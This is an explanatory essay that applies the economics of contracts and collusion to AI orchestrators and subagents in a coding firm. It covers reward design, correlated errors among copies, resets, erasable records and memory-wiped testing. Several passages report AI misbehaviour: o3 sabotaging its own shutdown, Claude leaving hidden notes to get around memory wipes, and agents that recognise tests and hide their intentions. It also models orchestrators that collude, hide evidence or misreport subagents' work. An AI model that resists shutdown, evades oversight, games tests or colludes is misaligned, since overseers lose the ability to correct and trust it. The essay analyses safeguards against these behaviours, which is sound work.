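Agarwal and colleagues provide better evidence about language models, because they trained two of them, each with a reward that depended on the other's behaviour. One model, the solver, writes a program or declines to answer. The other, the auditor, reads the program and either writes a test that should expose a fault or lets the program pass. In the invoice example, the solver would be the server-code subagent and the auditor would be the test writer.

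Their theory starts from the economics of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance and cost of being caught. Suppose the solver gains g by bluffing, and earns D less when the auditor catches a bad answer than when the answer is good. The auditor earns C for catching a bad answer, pays a for each check, and loses f for a false alarm. Neither side then gains by changing its behaviour when

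share of answers that the auditor checks = g/D

share of answers that are good = (C − a)/(C + f)

With C = 1, a = 0.1, f = 0.5, g = 0.2 and D = 1, the auditor checks 20% of answers, and 60% of answers are good. If the firm doubles D by punishing bad answers more harshly, the auditor checks only 10% of answers, and the share of good answers stays at 60%. Each check deters the solver more, so fewer checks keep it indifferent between giving good and bad answers. If the firm instead doubles the auditor's reward for catching a bad answer, the share of good answers rises to 76%.

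This is a reason for one party to set both contracts, because setting the solver's penalty without considering the auditor's reward may have no effect. It doesn't show whether that party should be the developer or the orchestrator.

Training doesn't generally settle at this balance, so Agarwal and colleagues changed the rewards as it went on. They scored each outcome by its value to the developer: 1 for a good program that passes, 0.5 for a bad one that the auditor catches, 0.1 for declining to answer, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a bad program that passes. They also wrote eight sets of rewards for the two models. After each of 80 rounds of training, a bandit algorithm chose the next set based on how well each had served the developer so far.

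Both models were versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with seven billion parameters. On programming problems kept out of training, wrong programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6% of all responses. With either of two fixed sets of rewards, or with the solver trained alone, the share ended between 59.8% and 62.2%.

Part of this improvement came from answering more selectively. On a separate benchmark, LiveCodeBench, the solver gave wrong programs for 57% of problems, compared with 84% for the solver trained on one of the fixed sets of rewards. But it declined to answer so often that it solved fewer problems overall than that other solver, and it scored lower on the developer's scale than the model had before training. Each method had only one training run. The main comparison covers only two fixed sets of rewards, so it doesn't show whether a different fixed set would have done as well.

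Even so, the experiment suggests that AI agents do respond to incentives. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver alone and gave it a positive reward for declining, it learned to decline almost every problem. Training a model on a score is risky because the model will respond to a badly chosen reward as readily as to a good one.

The experiment also resembles the arrangement in which the developer sets limits, since people wrote the eight sets of rewards and software chose among them. But the software chose only to raise the developer's score and received no reward of its own. An orchestrator that gives subagents part of its own reward would be less neutral.

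### AI managers that set bonuses

In a few older experiments, an AI manager set the size of its workers' rewards. In *M3RL*, Shu and Tian (2018) trained a manager to give each worker a goal and a bonus for reaching it. In one task, four workers collected resources from a map. The manager earned 3 for each resource collected under a contract and could offer a bonus of 1 or 2. Each worker valued its favourite type of resource at 1, whether or not it could collect that type. The manager couldn't see these preferences or skills, and some workers accepted contracts they couldn't carry out.

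The manager learned about the workers by recording how often each one reached each goal for each bonus. It eventually earned about as much reward as a manager that was told every worker's skills and preferences. It also adapted quickly when Shu and Tian replaced three quarters of the team every 2,000 episodes. This is good evidence that a manager can learn what its workers can do and how large a bonus they need while it is managing them.

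This setup is poor evidence that workers respond to bonuses, because most of its workers followed fixed rules that made them choose the goal with the highest total of preference and bonus. The manager also paid bonuses out of the value of the work, with no developer above it taking a portion. This is like the firm dealing with its subagents directly, so the setup can't show whether an extra layer reduces the subagents' pay.

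In *Managing multiple agents by automatically adjusting incentives* (Akatsuka, Teramoto and Courville, 2024), the workers also learned. They were three simulated factories that bought parts from either a cheap supplier with little capacity or an expensive one with plenty. Each factory preferred the cheap supplier, and the resulting delays hurt all three. A manager learned to pay the factories for orders from either supplier, and they began to buy more from the expensive one.

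The factories' average reward rose from 0.505 to 0.625. After paying the incentives, which were about 1% of the factories' reward, the manager had 0.610 per factory, also up from 0.505. But results varied about three times as much between training runs with the manager as without it, and Akatsuka and colleagues warn that cleverer agents might exploit the manager. The manager aimed to maximize the factories' total reward minus the incentives it paid, so its interests already matched those of the whole group.

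### Better results without paying anyone

A more recent orchestrator directs language models without offering them any reward. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin et al., 2025) trains the Conductor, a model with seven billion parameters, to direct much stronger models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. For each question, the Conductor writes a plan of up to five steps, each specifying an instruction, the worker that will carry it out, and the earlier answers that worker may see.

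The developers give the Conductor a reward of 1 if the final answer is right, 0.5 if it is wrong, and 0 if software can't read the plan. The workers get no training or reward. After 200 rounds of training on 960 problems, the Conductor had learned to ask some workers to plan and others to check or improve earlier answers.

| Test | Best single worker | Conductor |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 90.8% | 93.3% |
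| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 84.8% | 87.5% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 82.9% | 83.9% |
| Average of seven tests | 74.8% | 77.3% |

These gains fit Kolt's view that the problem is often competence. The workers were already willing to do what the Conductor asked, and the Conductor improved the result by choosing the right worker for each step and giving that worker better instructions. The gains also fit the earlier calculation, in which the firm got most of the value of an orchestrator's knowledge by letting the orchestrator choose the subagent but not the subagent's share.

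Nielsen and colleagues did not compare this with a version in which the workers had reward contracts, so rewards might have improved the results further. The Conductor's reward also does not depend on what the workers cost. If an orchestrator had to limit costs, it would need workers to use their tokens efficiently, and instructions alone might then be less effective.

### An experiment that varies only who sets the rewards

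None of the studies described here changes only who sets the subagents' rewards while keeping the task and the agents the same. None has a language model write the reward rule, either. Agarwal and colleagues' software chose from a list that people had written, and Shu and Tian fixed the possible bonuses in advance.

A developer could run the missing experiment on a large set of coding jobs like the invoice export, with the same orchestrator and subagents throughout. The developer would first have to vary the subagents' shares at random to check whether the subagents respond. If they don't, every arrangement will produce the same work, and comparing the arrangements won't show who should set the rewards.

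If they do respond, the simplest model from the earlier calculations, with a feature worth 1 dollar and an orchestrator that owns nothing, makes clear predictions:

| Who sets the subagent's share | Subagent's share, and chance of success | Firm earns per job |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Firm | 0.50 | $0.25 |
| Orchestrator, which keeps whatever it doesn't pass on | 0.25 | $0.125 |
| The same, but with a minimum share of 0.40 | 0.40 | $0.24 |
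| Orchestrator, for 1% of what is left after the subagent's pay | 0.50 | $0.248 |

The third row shows what a limit could achieve. If the orchestrator must pass on at least 0.40, the firm can offer it just 0.40 and avoid nearly all of the loss. (The orchestrator then earns nothing, so a real one would need slightly more.)

By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a success rate of 50% from one of 25% would take about 60 jobs per arrangement, and distinguishing 50% from 45% would take about 1,600. The most useful measure of success would be whether the work passes tests that no agent has seen and no contract rewards. The developer should also record the tokens used, the rewards paid, and whether the orchestrator offers the same terms when it gets the same job twice.

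Three additions would help explain the results. First, subagents on some jobs could get instructions but no reward contract, as in the Conductor. If these jobs turn out equally well, it matters much less who sets the contracts. Second, on only half of the jobs, the developer could give whoever writes its contracts everything the orchestrator has read. Any advantage of the orchestrator that disappears on those jobs must have come from its information. Third, the orchestrator could write its own reward rule on some jobs, for comparison with one written by engineers.

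The experiment would need two versions, because subagents that read their contracts in a prompt may behave differently from those trained on the same rewards. The prompt version takes little compute, since the same models can work under every arrangement. The training version needs separate training for each arrangement, with several runs of each to tell a real difference from luck.

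## Copying and state changes: when the agent rewarded is not a lasting individual

The missing experiment would test the same subagents under every arrangement. A firm can do this only because it can copy the subagents and start each copy in the same state. Employers can't do this with people, and economists built their models around people. They assumed that workers are scarce, could work elsewhere and make mistakes independently, and that every contract has one payee. They also assumed that whoever earns a reward will still be there to receive it, with the same memories and wants.

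### Workers without outside options

The invoice firm's own test writer can't work elsewhere, and a second one costs only its computing time, so the firm needn't pay anything to attract or keep it. But copying doesn't remove the cost of hidden effort. In the simplest earlier calculation, the subagent earned an average of 1/8 of a dollar. It would earn the same if a thousand identical copies were available, since any copy given a smaller share would also work less.

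One reason to let managers set pay in a human firm is that they know what it takes to hire locally. A senior AI agent has no such advantage when the firm runs the subagents itself, so the case for having the developer set their rewards is stronger. The advantage remains when outside companies supply the subagents.

Plentiful copies may also weaken the threat of replacement. A dismissed employee may struggle to find an equally good job, but a subagent replaced by its own copy loses something only if it cares which of the two does the work.

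### Which copies a reward motivates

*How to Count AIs*, a law article by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), illustrates this problem with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either behaves badly, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to what Betty did, and only punishing both will deter them. Arbel and colleagues conclude that the law has to count AI agents by their goals, and reward contracts have to do the same.

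The firm's earnings can depend heavily on whose rewards each copy cares about. Suppose 25 copies earn equal shares of one measure of their total output, nobody can pay in advance, and nobody minds risk. If each copy cares only about its own reward, the firm can earn at most 0.25, as in the earlier team example. If each copy cares about the rewards of all 25, it works 25 times as hard for the same share, and the firm can earn 25/4 = 6.25, as much as it would by measuring each copy separately.

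There is little evidence on which case is more realistic. Arbel and colleagues cite a test by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend their self-interest to their copies. But the test did not examine how models respond to rewards, and the models may have been reacting to a more dramatic prompt.

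Copying also makes it unclear who owns a reward. If the orchestrator copies a subagent that has saved 10 dollars of credit, the two resulting agents could have 10 dollars each or 5 each. If they have 10 each, anyone who can make copies can also create credit. Sometimes neither agent is obviously the original, because a copy may include only the model's parameters, or also its instructions, or the whole conversation so far.

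Arbel and colleagues propose giving the contract to a lasting legal entity instead. Humans would own this "algorithmic corporation" and AIs would run it. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. Its owner would give a digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to the AIs below it. Because the manager would need the corporation's resources to pursue the manager's own goals, it would have a reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. Badly managed corporations would eventually run out of money.

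This is a strong form of delegated contracting, and an entity with property could pay the upfront fee that an orchestrator without property can't. However, the proposal is untested, and the prediction that bad managers will disappear depends on long-run competition. Inside one firm, the developer can solve the ownership problem more simply by keeping one account for each role, such as "test writer", regardless of which copy fills it.

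### Mistakes that copies share

Hadfield and Koh point out that copies of one agent, both within a firm and across firms, make correlated mistakes that do not cancel out. The team model shows what this does to contracts. Suppose each of n copies adds an error with variance σ² to the measure of the team's output, and the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ. The total noise consists of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, which add up to

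σ²·[(1 − ρ)·n + ρ·n²]

Averaging over more copies removes the effect of the first part but not of the second. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a paper on AI agents in financial markets, calls the remaining effect a floor that adding agents cannot lower.

With this noise in Ray's formulas and no supervisor, the firm's profit is largest when 1/n + ρ·r·c·σ²·n is smallest. The best team size and share are therefore

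n = 1/√(ρ·r·c·σ²)

b = q/(2 + (1 − ρ)·√(r·c·σ²/ρ))

The table uses r·c·σ² = 0.01, with q and c both equal to 1.

| Correlation ρ | Best number of copies | Share | Firm's profit |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | 10 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 12 | 0.49 | 2.9 |
| 0.40 | 16 | 0.48 | 3.8 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 0.47 | 4.7 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.33 | 16.7 |

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an error correlation of about 0.70 between agents running on the same model and 0.40 between agents from four different model families. Increasing the group from 5 copies to 40 did not make its forecasts more accurate, and 40 copies were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent agents.

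Other measurements suggest switching models may help even less. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, whereas human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models agree more on their wrong answers when they share a developer or basic design, and when they are more accurate. None of these studies measured errors in long coding jobs, so the right ρ for the invoice firm could be quite different.

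When errors are strongly correlated, Ray's invariance roughly holds and the best share stays close to one half of q, but choosing the number of copies takes more care. A firm that ran 100 copies with a correlation of 0.70 would have to cut the share to 0.014, and would earn only 0.7 instead of 2.9. The developer can estimate the correlation from many past jobs, while an orchestrator sees one job and often runs on the same model as its subagents. The developer therefore has a reason to cap the number of copies, even if the orchestrator chooses how many to start within that cap.

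Like the rest of Ray's model, these formulas need agents that dislike risk and can pay in advance. A simpler case without either assumption also favours caution about copies. Suppose the firm gets two copies to write the same feature, gives each a share b if its own version works, and earns 1 dollar if at least one version works. Each copy succeeds with probability b. If ρ is now the correlation between their successes, the firm earns

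(2 − ρ)·b − (3 − ρ)·b²

which is at most (2 − ρ)²/(4(3 − ρ)). One copy alone would earn the firm 0.25. Two copies earn it 0.33 if their successes are independent, but only 0.18 if ρ is 0.70. The second copy is worth its reward only if ρ is below about 0.38, so even two different models with a correlation of 0.40 would earn the firm slightly less than one.

### Comparing copies with one another

If the firm can measure each copy separately, it can reward each one based on how its score compares with the others'. Suppose twelve copies write tests for the same broken server code, which lowers all their scores. If each copy is rewarded for the difference between its own score and the average of the other eleven, the shared loss cancels out.

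With a correlation of 0.70, the comparison reduces the noise in a copy's pay to about a third of σ². If r·c·σ² is 1, the best share rises from 0.50 to 0.75, and the firm's profit per copy rises from 0.25 to 0.38. The orchestrator is well placed to make these comparisons because it knows which subagents had the same materials and equally hard subtasks.

Comparing copies with each other can't reveal a fault they all share. If all twelve test writers misunderstand how to round currency amounts, all their scores fall and the differences between them stay the same. Wu and colleagues' method has this limitation because it compares each attempt with the average of four. If all four fail in the same way, the comparison gives no reason to correct any of them.

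Asking the copies to vote doesn't solve the problem either. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), Claude predicted how individual voters would vote, and for more than 99% of them it gave the same answer in all five runs. Using five runs instead of one did not improve how well the worst-served group of voters was represented. *Odds Law* (2026) proves a general limit on majority voting. If 5% of jobs contain something that most copies will get wrong, a majority vote among a very large number of copies will still be wrong on those 5%.

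Unanimity can mislead even more. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models judged the same items. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with a predicted 99.99% for independent judges of similar accuracy. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) points out that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality if errors are more correlated when the work is bad.

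For example, suppose each copy approves good code 80% of the time and bad code 20% of the time. The copies err independently on good code, but they share a blind spot on bad code, so they all approve it or all reject it. One approval is then four times as likely for good code as for bad. Five copies all approve good code 33% of the time and bad code 20% of the time, so their unanimous approval is much weaker evidence of good code than a single copy's approval. Ten copies all approve good code only 11% of the time but still all approve bad code 20% of the time, so their unanimous approval would be a sign that the code is bad.

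Giving copies different instructions helps somewhat. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), agents with different personas gave less similar answers and succeeded more often than agents that shared one. But *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) shows that varying the prompts cannot remove an error that comes from their shared model. To find such an error, the firm needs evidence from outside the group, such as customer complaints or tests that its own engineers wrote. The developer should therefore tie part of the reward to this evidence, even if the orchestrator compares the copies.

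### What can change before a reward arrives

Several people and programs can alter an AI agent between the promise of a reward and its payment.

| Change | Who can usually make it | Effect on an earlier promise |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Reset to an empty context | Developer or orchestrator | The agent doesn't know about the promise unless someone repeats it |
| New instructions or memory | Developer or orchestrator | The agent may read different terms or a different account of its past work |
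| Retraining | Company that controls the model | The agent may expect different results from its actions or no longer want the reward |

A training score avoids most of these problems because it is used to change the model, not to promise the agent a later reward. Every later copy of the model inherits the change, even though the run that earned the score has ended. Payments, computing budgets and the prospect of future work depend much more on what happens to the particular agent.

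### Promises and deferred pay

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* models an agent that earns a bonus for each verified success and loses all later bonuses after a verified failure. Suppose the bonus is $1 and the firm verifies every result. Careful work succeeds 80% of the time and costs the agent $0.40, while careless work succeeds 50% of the time and costs nothing. The agent nets an average of $0.40 per job from careful work and $0.50 from careless work, so its only reason to be careful is to protect its later bonuses.

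Let δ be the weight that the agent gives to the next job relative to this one. The weight is lower if the agent might not survive in its present form. According to the paper's Theorem 1, the agent works carefully if

δ ≥ (0.50 − 0.40)/0.50 = 0.20

This threshold is too low. The formula assumes that a careless agent is always caught and a careful one never is, but here careless work succeeds half the time and careful work fails one time in five. Accounting for both raises the threshold to 0.50. The direction of the result is still right, because an agent with less of a future has less reason to be careful.

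If the firm resets the agent after every job, δ is zero. A bonus of about 1.33 dollars would still make careful work worthwhile on its own, provided that the agent receives it before the reset, but the firm would then pay an average of 1.07 dollars per job instead of 0.80. The paper therefore goes too far when it claims that no bonus can keep such an agent working hard if effort is costly.

The paper also proposes a "tenure reserve", pay that the agent receives only if it stays for a minimum number of performance reviews. The risk of resets quickly reduces the reserve's value. If an agent has a 5% chance of being reset after each job, it has a 36% chance of lasting 20 jobs, so a $10 reserve is worth about $3.60 at the start.

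Whoever owes the reserve can also gain by resetting the agent just before payment is due. An orchestrator that keeps whatever it doesn't pay out could start a fresh test writer after the nineteenth job and blame a cluttered context. The paper's proposed system records every reset, which would make this easier to notice. A firm could also remove this incentive by holding the reserve itself and passing any forfeited pay to the other subagents. The orchestrator could still reset subagents for good technical reasons, but it wouldn't profit from doing so.

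The same paper reports 240 runs with two language models on 60 tasks. Describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success, but changing the computing resources for each task did. On the hardest group of tasks, success rose from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. Better resources can improve results without increasing motivation, so this is little evidence that the models responded to a reward. The paper's results on lasting agents come from a simulator whose agents are designed to respond to tenure, so they don't show whether a language model would.

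The paper proposes testing whether an incentive works by measuring its elasticity. This is the percentage change in the value the firm gets per unit of cost when one term of the contract rises by 1%. If a 25% larger bonus raised value per unit of cost by 5%, the elasticity would be 0.2. To measure this, the firm would change the term on randomly chosen tasks and keep everything else the same.

The measure is more useful for bonuses than for budgets, because a larger token budget can improve results even if the agent ignores the contract. The firm would also need to repeat the measurement after each important state change. The developer can do this across many jobs, while an orchestrator that exists for one job can't.

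### Records that an agent can erase

A lasting record could partly replace a lasting agent. The firm could keep a history of each test writer's work and offer better terms to those with good histories. Whether this works depends on who can edit the history.

*Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2025) models a large population in which players meet a new partner every period and see the partner's record but not the partner's age. If players can erase entries, a player can always keep its current record by deleting the latest entry, so its prospects never get worse. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff now, so it is worthwhile only if it noticeably improves those prospects. They can't keep improving forever, so the player eventually has no reason to cooperate.

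Suppose the best record is worth 10 more to a player than an empty one, and each act of cooperation has to raise the record's value by at least 1. The player will then cooperate about 10 times at most, which is 10% of the jobs in a life of 100 but only 1% in a life of 1,000.

Pei proves that sufficiently long-lived players almost never cooperate if they can erase entries from their records. The same holds if they can add false entries and the entries are noisy signals of what they did. Players with very short lives don't cooperate either, because they have too little future to protect. Players with lives of intermediate length can cooperate to some extent, under further conditions. A longer life therefore helps only if the record is secure, which qualifies the conclusion of *Incentive-Responsive Agents*.

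The power to erase can also harm the player who has it. In *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2024), Pei studies one long-lived player who can easily erase its own actions, and finds that its payoff is close to the lowest that others can force on it. Others give a clean record little weight because any player could get one by erasing its bad actions.

A firm knows which subagents it is using, and it can prevent tampering by storing their records where neither they nor the orchestrator can change them. New copies are harder to deal with because starting one has the same effect as erasing the whole record. The firm could attach the record to a combination of model and instructions, so that a new copy inherits the history of earlier ones. Both measures are easier for the developer than for the orchestrator, because the developer sees all the jobs and controls the storage.

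Forgetting also has uses. *Conditional Recall* (2025) observes that an agent that can prove it has forgotten past offers can't maintain a threat based on its reputation, which may make bargaining quicker. It proposes running agents on sealed hardware that deletes sensitive information after use. An orchestrator could negotiate this way with an outside supplier's agent while the firm keeps its own record of the final terms.

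### Tests that an agent cannot remember

The power to copy and reset an agent can replace a reward contract. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies a principal that can't pay or punish an agent and can only decide whether to use it. The principal first runs the agent on practice tasks and erases its memory each time, so the agent never knows whether a task is real.

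Suppose the invoice firm wants to know whether an orchestrator will write self-serving contracts. A self-serving orchestrator gains 1 from doing so on a real job, loses 1 from behaving well on one, and gets 0 if the firm doesn't use it. The firm runs N tests and uses the orchestrator only if it behaves well in all of them. If it behaves well with probability p each time, its average payoff is

pᴺ·(1 − 2p)

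This is largest at p = N/(2(N + 1)). With three tests, p is 3/8 and the orchestrator passes all of them about 5% of the time, compared with about 1.3% for five tests. An orchestrator that shares the firm's aims always passes.

Tests can also improve the behaviour of a self-serving orchestrator that the firm decides to use. If the orchestrator's gain from misbehaving is 3 instead of 1, it will behave well up to three quarters of the time in return for being used. The firm can commit to using any orchestrator that behaves well in slightly less than three quarters of a large number of tests. If the firm gains 1 from good behaviour and loses 1 from bad, it earns close to 0.5 per job even from a self-serving orchestrator.

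This second use of testing works only if the firm commits in advance to acting on the results. Otherwise, a firm that expected to profit from a self-serving orchestrator would deploy it whatever the tests showed, and the orchestrator would have no reason to behave well. A firm that can't commit can still screen out bad orchestrators, but only if the orchestrators forget each test. Chen and colleagues show that testing is worthless if the agent remembers the tests and the principal can't commit.

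The model assumes the agent chooses at random each time. Language models are often more consistent, as Claude's nearly identical answers in five runs suggest. Consistency makes copies poor checks on each other, but it also means that one copy's behavior is a good guide to what another will do. An orchestrator that always responds to the same input in the same way can't pass a test and then misbehave on an identical job.

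The bigger difficulty is making tests look real. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) notes that an agent that can recognise a test may hide its intentions until deployment. Chen and colleagues find that screening works even if the agent has partial clues, as long as each clue it might see on a real job also appears in the tests. Agents may also try to get around the memory loss. According to Hadfield and Koh, in a safety test where Claude expected Anthropic to wipe its memory, it tried to leave hidden notes for future instances of itself.

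An orchestrator could test subagents this way, but someone else has to test the orchestrator. The developer is the natural choice because it controls the orchestrator's memory, can make practice jobs from past ones and decides whether to deploy it. This gives the developer some control even over an orchestrator that doesn't care about money.

### Beliefs and wants that change

An agent responds to what it expects to earn from a contract, and training or a new prompt can change that expectation. In the earlier test-writer example, great care costs the agent 1 more than ordinary care and raises the chance of a result worth 7 from 1/2 to 5/6. Paying 3 for that result is just enough to get great care. If retraining leads the agent to think that great care succeeds only 3/4 of the time, it needs a payment of 4. A firm that still offers 3 will get ordinary care and keep 2.50 on average instead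 of 3.50.

Mistaken beliefs can also benefit the firm. An agent that thinks great care always succeeds will accept a payment of 2. The firm then keeps 4.33, and the agent loses 0.33 on average without expecting to. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern on average in 20 small, randomly generated problems. When the agent's beliefs were wrong, the principal promised more but paid less, and it earned more than when beliefs were shared.

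To profit from such beliefs, or even to avoid a serious mistake, the principal has to learn what they are. Yılmaz and colleagues let the principal choose among about 300 possible sets of beliefs by watching the agent's actions. It could learn nothing about the beliefs from the results, which depended only on the true odds. When the agent made three decisions per round, the principal identified the right beliefs within 200 rounds. With one decision per round, it sometimes didn't. Even small errors in its estimate could lead to large losses.

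The agent's beliefs stayed the same throughout the experiment. In practice, a supplier might retrain its model before the firm had finished learning. The firm's records would also be less useful if the orchestrator gave a subagent new instructions halfway through a job. The orchestrator would know about those instructions, which is a reason to let it adjust the terms within limits. After retraining, neither the orchestrator nor the developer has relevant experience, but the developer can gain it faster by running many copies on test jobs.

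Retraining can also change what an agent wants. A subagent promised more computing time next week may no longer want it by then, and if it foresees this, the promise may not motivate it now. Anthropic has promised to preserve the parameters of its models, partly because a model might otherwise act to avoid being shut down. Arbel and colleagues point out that such a promise can work only if what the company preserves shares the agent's goals. If the goals belong to one conversation rather than to the whole model, saving the parameters gives that agent little reason to cooperate.

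A firm that trains its own subagents can choose their preferences and set their rewards to match. A firm that rents a model can't, so it should keep using the same version while a promise is outstanding and retest its contracts before switching to a new version.

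## Misreporting and side contracts between orchestrator and subagents

Testing a contract on many copies of a subagent helps only if the firm knows how well each copy did. Most economic models assume it does. In the standard model in Mookherjee's survey, the principal can observe each agent's output at no cost, and only the agent's own cost is hidden. The invoice firm can see whether the export button works, but for most subtasks it has to rely on the orchestrator's report of how well a subagent did.

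In the earlier example with 25 subagents, a supervisor that reported one false unit of output would gain 1.77 and each subagent would gain 0.5, so the firm would pay 14.27 for output that doesn't exist. Because the subagents also gain, one that notices the false report has no reason to tell the firm.

One response is to weaken the incentive. Take the simplest earlier case, in which a feature is worth 1 dollar, the chance of success equals the subagent's effort e, and effort costs e²/2. Suppose the subagent can also pad the measure by an amount p, which costs it k·p²/2 and adds nothing of value. With a share b, it chooses e = b and p = b/k, and the firm keeps

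b − b²·(1 + 1/k)

The best share is k/(2(k + 1)), where k is the cost of padding relative to real work. If the two cost the same, the share falls from 0.50 to 0.25, and the firm earns 12.5 cents instead of 25. If padding costs four times as much, the share is 0.40 and the firm earns 20 cents. The firm should therefore pay a smaller share for results that are easier to fake.

### A supervisor that hides evidence

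The economic theory of collusion goes back to a 1986 paper by Jean Tirole, which Mookherjee summarises. In Tirole's model, an agent knows whether conditions are easy or hard, and a supervisor sometimes finds proof either way. The supervisor can hide this proof but can't forge it.

Suppose testing costs the test writer $1.00 if the server code is tangled and $0.60 if it is tidy. The firm wants the tests either way and doesn't know which kind of code it has, so it pays $1.00, and the test writer gains 40 cents if the code is tidy. If the orchestrator reports proof that the code is tidy, the firm can pay $0.60 instead. But the test writer would give the orchestrator up to 40 cents to withhold the proof, and an orchestrator on a fixed salary loses nothing by agreeing.

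Tirole's principal rewards the supervisor for evidence and weakens the agent's incentives, which leaves less to gain from hiding the evidence. Here the firm would have to offer the orchestrator 40 cents for proof. If proof turns up on a quarter of jobs, the reward averages 10 cents, and an orchestrator that doesn't mind risk will accept a salary 10 cents lower, so the firm loses nothing to collusion. If the orchestrator has no salary to cut, it keeps the reward. The firm then pays $1.00 whichever agent gets the 40 cents, so the proof saves it nothing.

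The firm does better if bribes lose value when they are paid. If half of a bribe's value is lost in the transfer, perhaps because the test writer can offer only tokens that the orchestrator hardly needs, a reward of 20 cents is enough instead of 40. A subagent also has less to offer if unspent budgets return to a common pool, as they do in Ye and Tan's system.

*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds a second kind of deal, in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. This could be hard to spot in an AI system, because an orchestrator that has agreed not to read the tests looks the same as one that skips them to save tokens.

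### When delegation does no worse

Side contracts also damage central contracting, because a developer who sets every contract often relies on what the agents report about each other. *Decentralization and Collusion* (Baliga and Sjöström, 1998) compares central and delegated contracting when agents can collude and nobody's pay can fall below zero. In the model, two agents work in sequence. The second sees how hard the first worked, nobody else sees how hard the second works, and the principal sees only whether the project succeeds.

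Suppose the subagent handling the server code goes first and the orchestrator, which merges the work, goes second. Working carefully costs the subagent 8 cents and the orchestrator 4 cents, and the chances of success are as follows.

| | Orchestrator careful | Orchestrator careless |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Subagent careful | 80% | 60% |
| Subagent careless | 40% | 20% |

The orchestrator must keep at least 20 cents per success for care to be worthwhile, because care costs it 4 cents and raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points. Under central contracting, the firm pays it that amount and asks it how carefully the subagent worked. If the orchestrator reports careful work and the feature succeeds, the firm pays the subagent 10 cents, which just covers the subagent's cost. The firm pays 24 cents on average. But a careless subagent would be willing to split its 10 cents with the orchestrator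 in exchange for a good report, and the orchestrator's own pay doesn't depend on what it reports.

Now suppose the firm pays the orchestrator 30 cents per success and lets it pay the subagent. The orchestrator offers 10 cents for careful code because it then earns an average of 12 cents after costs, compared with 8 if it pays nothing and accepts careless code. The firm again pays 24 cents on average, and there is no longer a report to falsify. If neither agent could see the other's work, the firm would have to pay 32.

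Collusion raises the firm's costs when the subagent's care is expensive. If care costs the subagent 20 cents, it needs 25 cents per success. Without collusion, the firm could get careful work from both agents for 45 cents per success. But an orchestrator with 45 cents to divide would earn 12 cents by paying for careful code and 14 by accepting careless code, so the firm has to offer it 50. This raises the average cost from 36 cents to 40. Baliga and Sjöström prove that, with collusion, no scheme based on reports can do better.

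More generally, they find that some contract without reports always does as well as the best central scheme, but the orchestrator is not always the right agent to hold it. If care takes the subagent a lot of effort but makes the orchestrator's care more productive, it can be better to reward the subagent and let it reward the orchestrator, or to reward both and let them bargain. The subagent then has an extra reason to write good code, because good code reduces the bonus that the orchestrator needs.

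The result has three important conditions:

- **The firm can verify success itself.** If the orchestrator reports the final result too, the result doesn't apply.
- **The orchestrator can see how carefully the subagent worked.**
- **The agents can enforce side contracts and see each other's pay and messages.**

A developer can keep the third condition from holding by paying secretly and sometimes paying nothing. An agent can then always claim that it received no money, so the other agent has no reason to believe its promise to pay a bribe. Secret reports also make collusion difficult. Central contracting then costs 36 cents again and does better than delegation. An AI developer could easily give each subagent a private channel for its reports. But Baliga and Sjöström warn that a principal may persuade one agent to send whatever message cuts the other's pay, which would worry an outside supplier.

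*Collusion and Delegation* (Laffont and Martimort, 1998) finds that central contracting is at least as good as delegation if the agents can communicate freely with the principal, but that delegation can be better if they can't. According to Mookherjee, delegation's advantage depends on the principal having to treat the two agents alike, for example because it can track only the sum of their reported costs. Controlling collusion requires treating them differently, and delegation does so by putting one above the other. A developer that logs each agent's reports separately doesn't have to treat them alike. Mookherjee also questions the assumption that formal authority gives an agent more bargaining power in secret deals, without which delegation can at best equal central contracting.

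Later work disagrees about whether delegation does as well as central contracting. *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) finds that the two are equally good when the supervisor does no production itself and knows more than the principal but less than the agent. Its model has two cost levels and two possible signals, whereas a model by Gorkem Celik with three cost levels favours central contracting. *Collusion and delegation under information control* (2020) explains that the main difference is that an agent who refuses the side contract still has the principal's contract under central contracting but has nothing to fall back on under delegation.

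This gives the developer a reason to keep a direct contract open to every subagent. Mookherjee describes a scheme by Alberto Motta in which the agent can choose an option that removes the supervisor. The scheme overcomes collusion completely, provided the agent and supervisor can't collude before deciding whether to take part. Before the test writer hears from the orchestrator, the invoice firm could let it choose to have the firm's own software grade its work.

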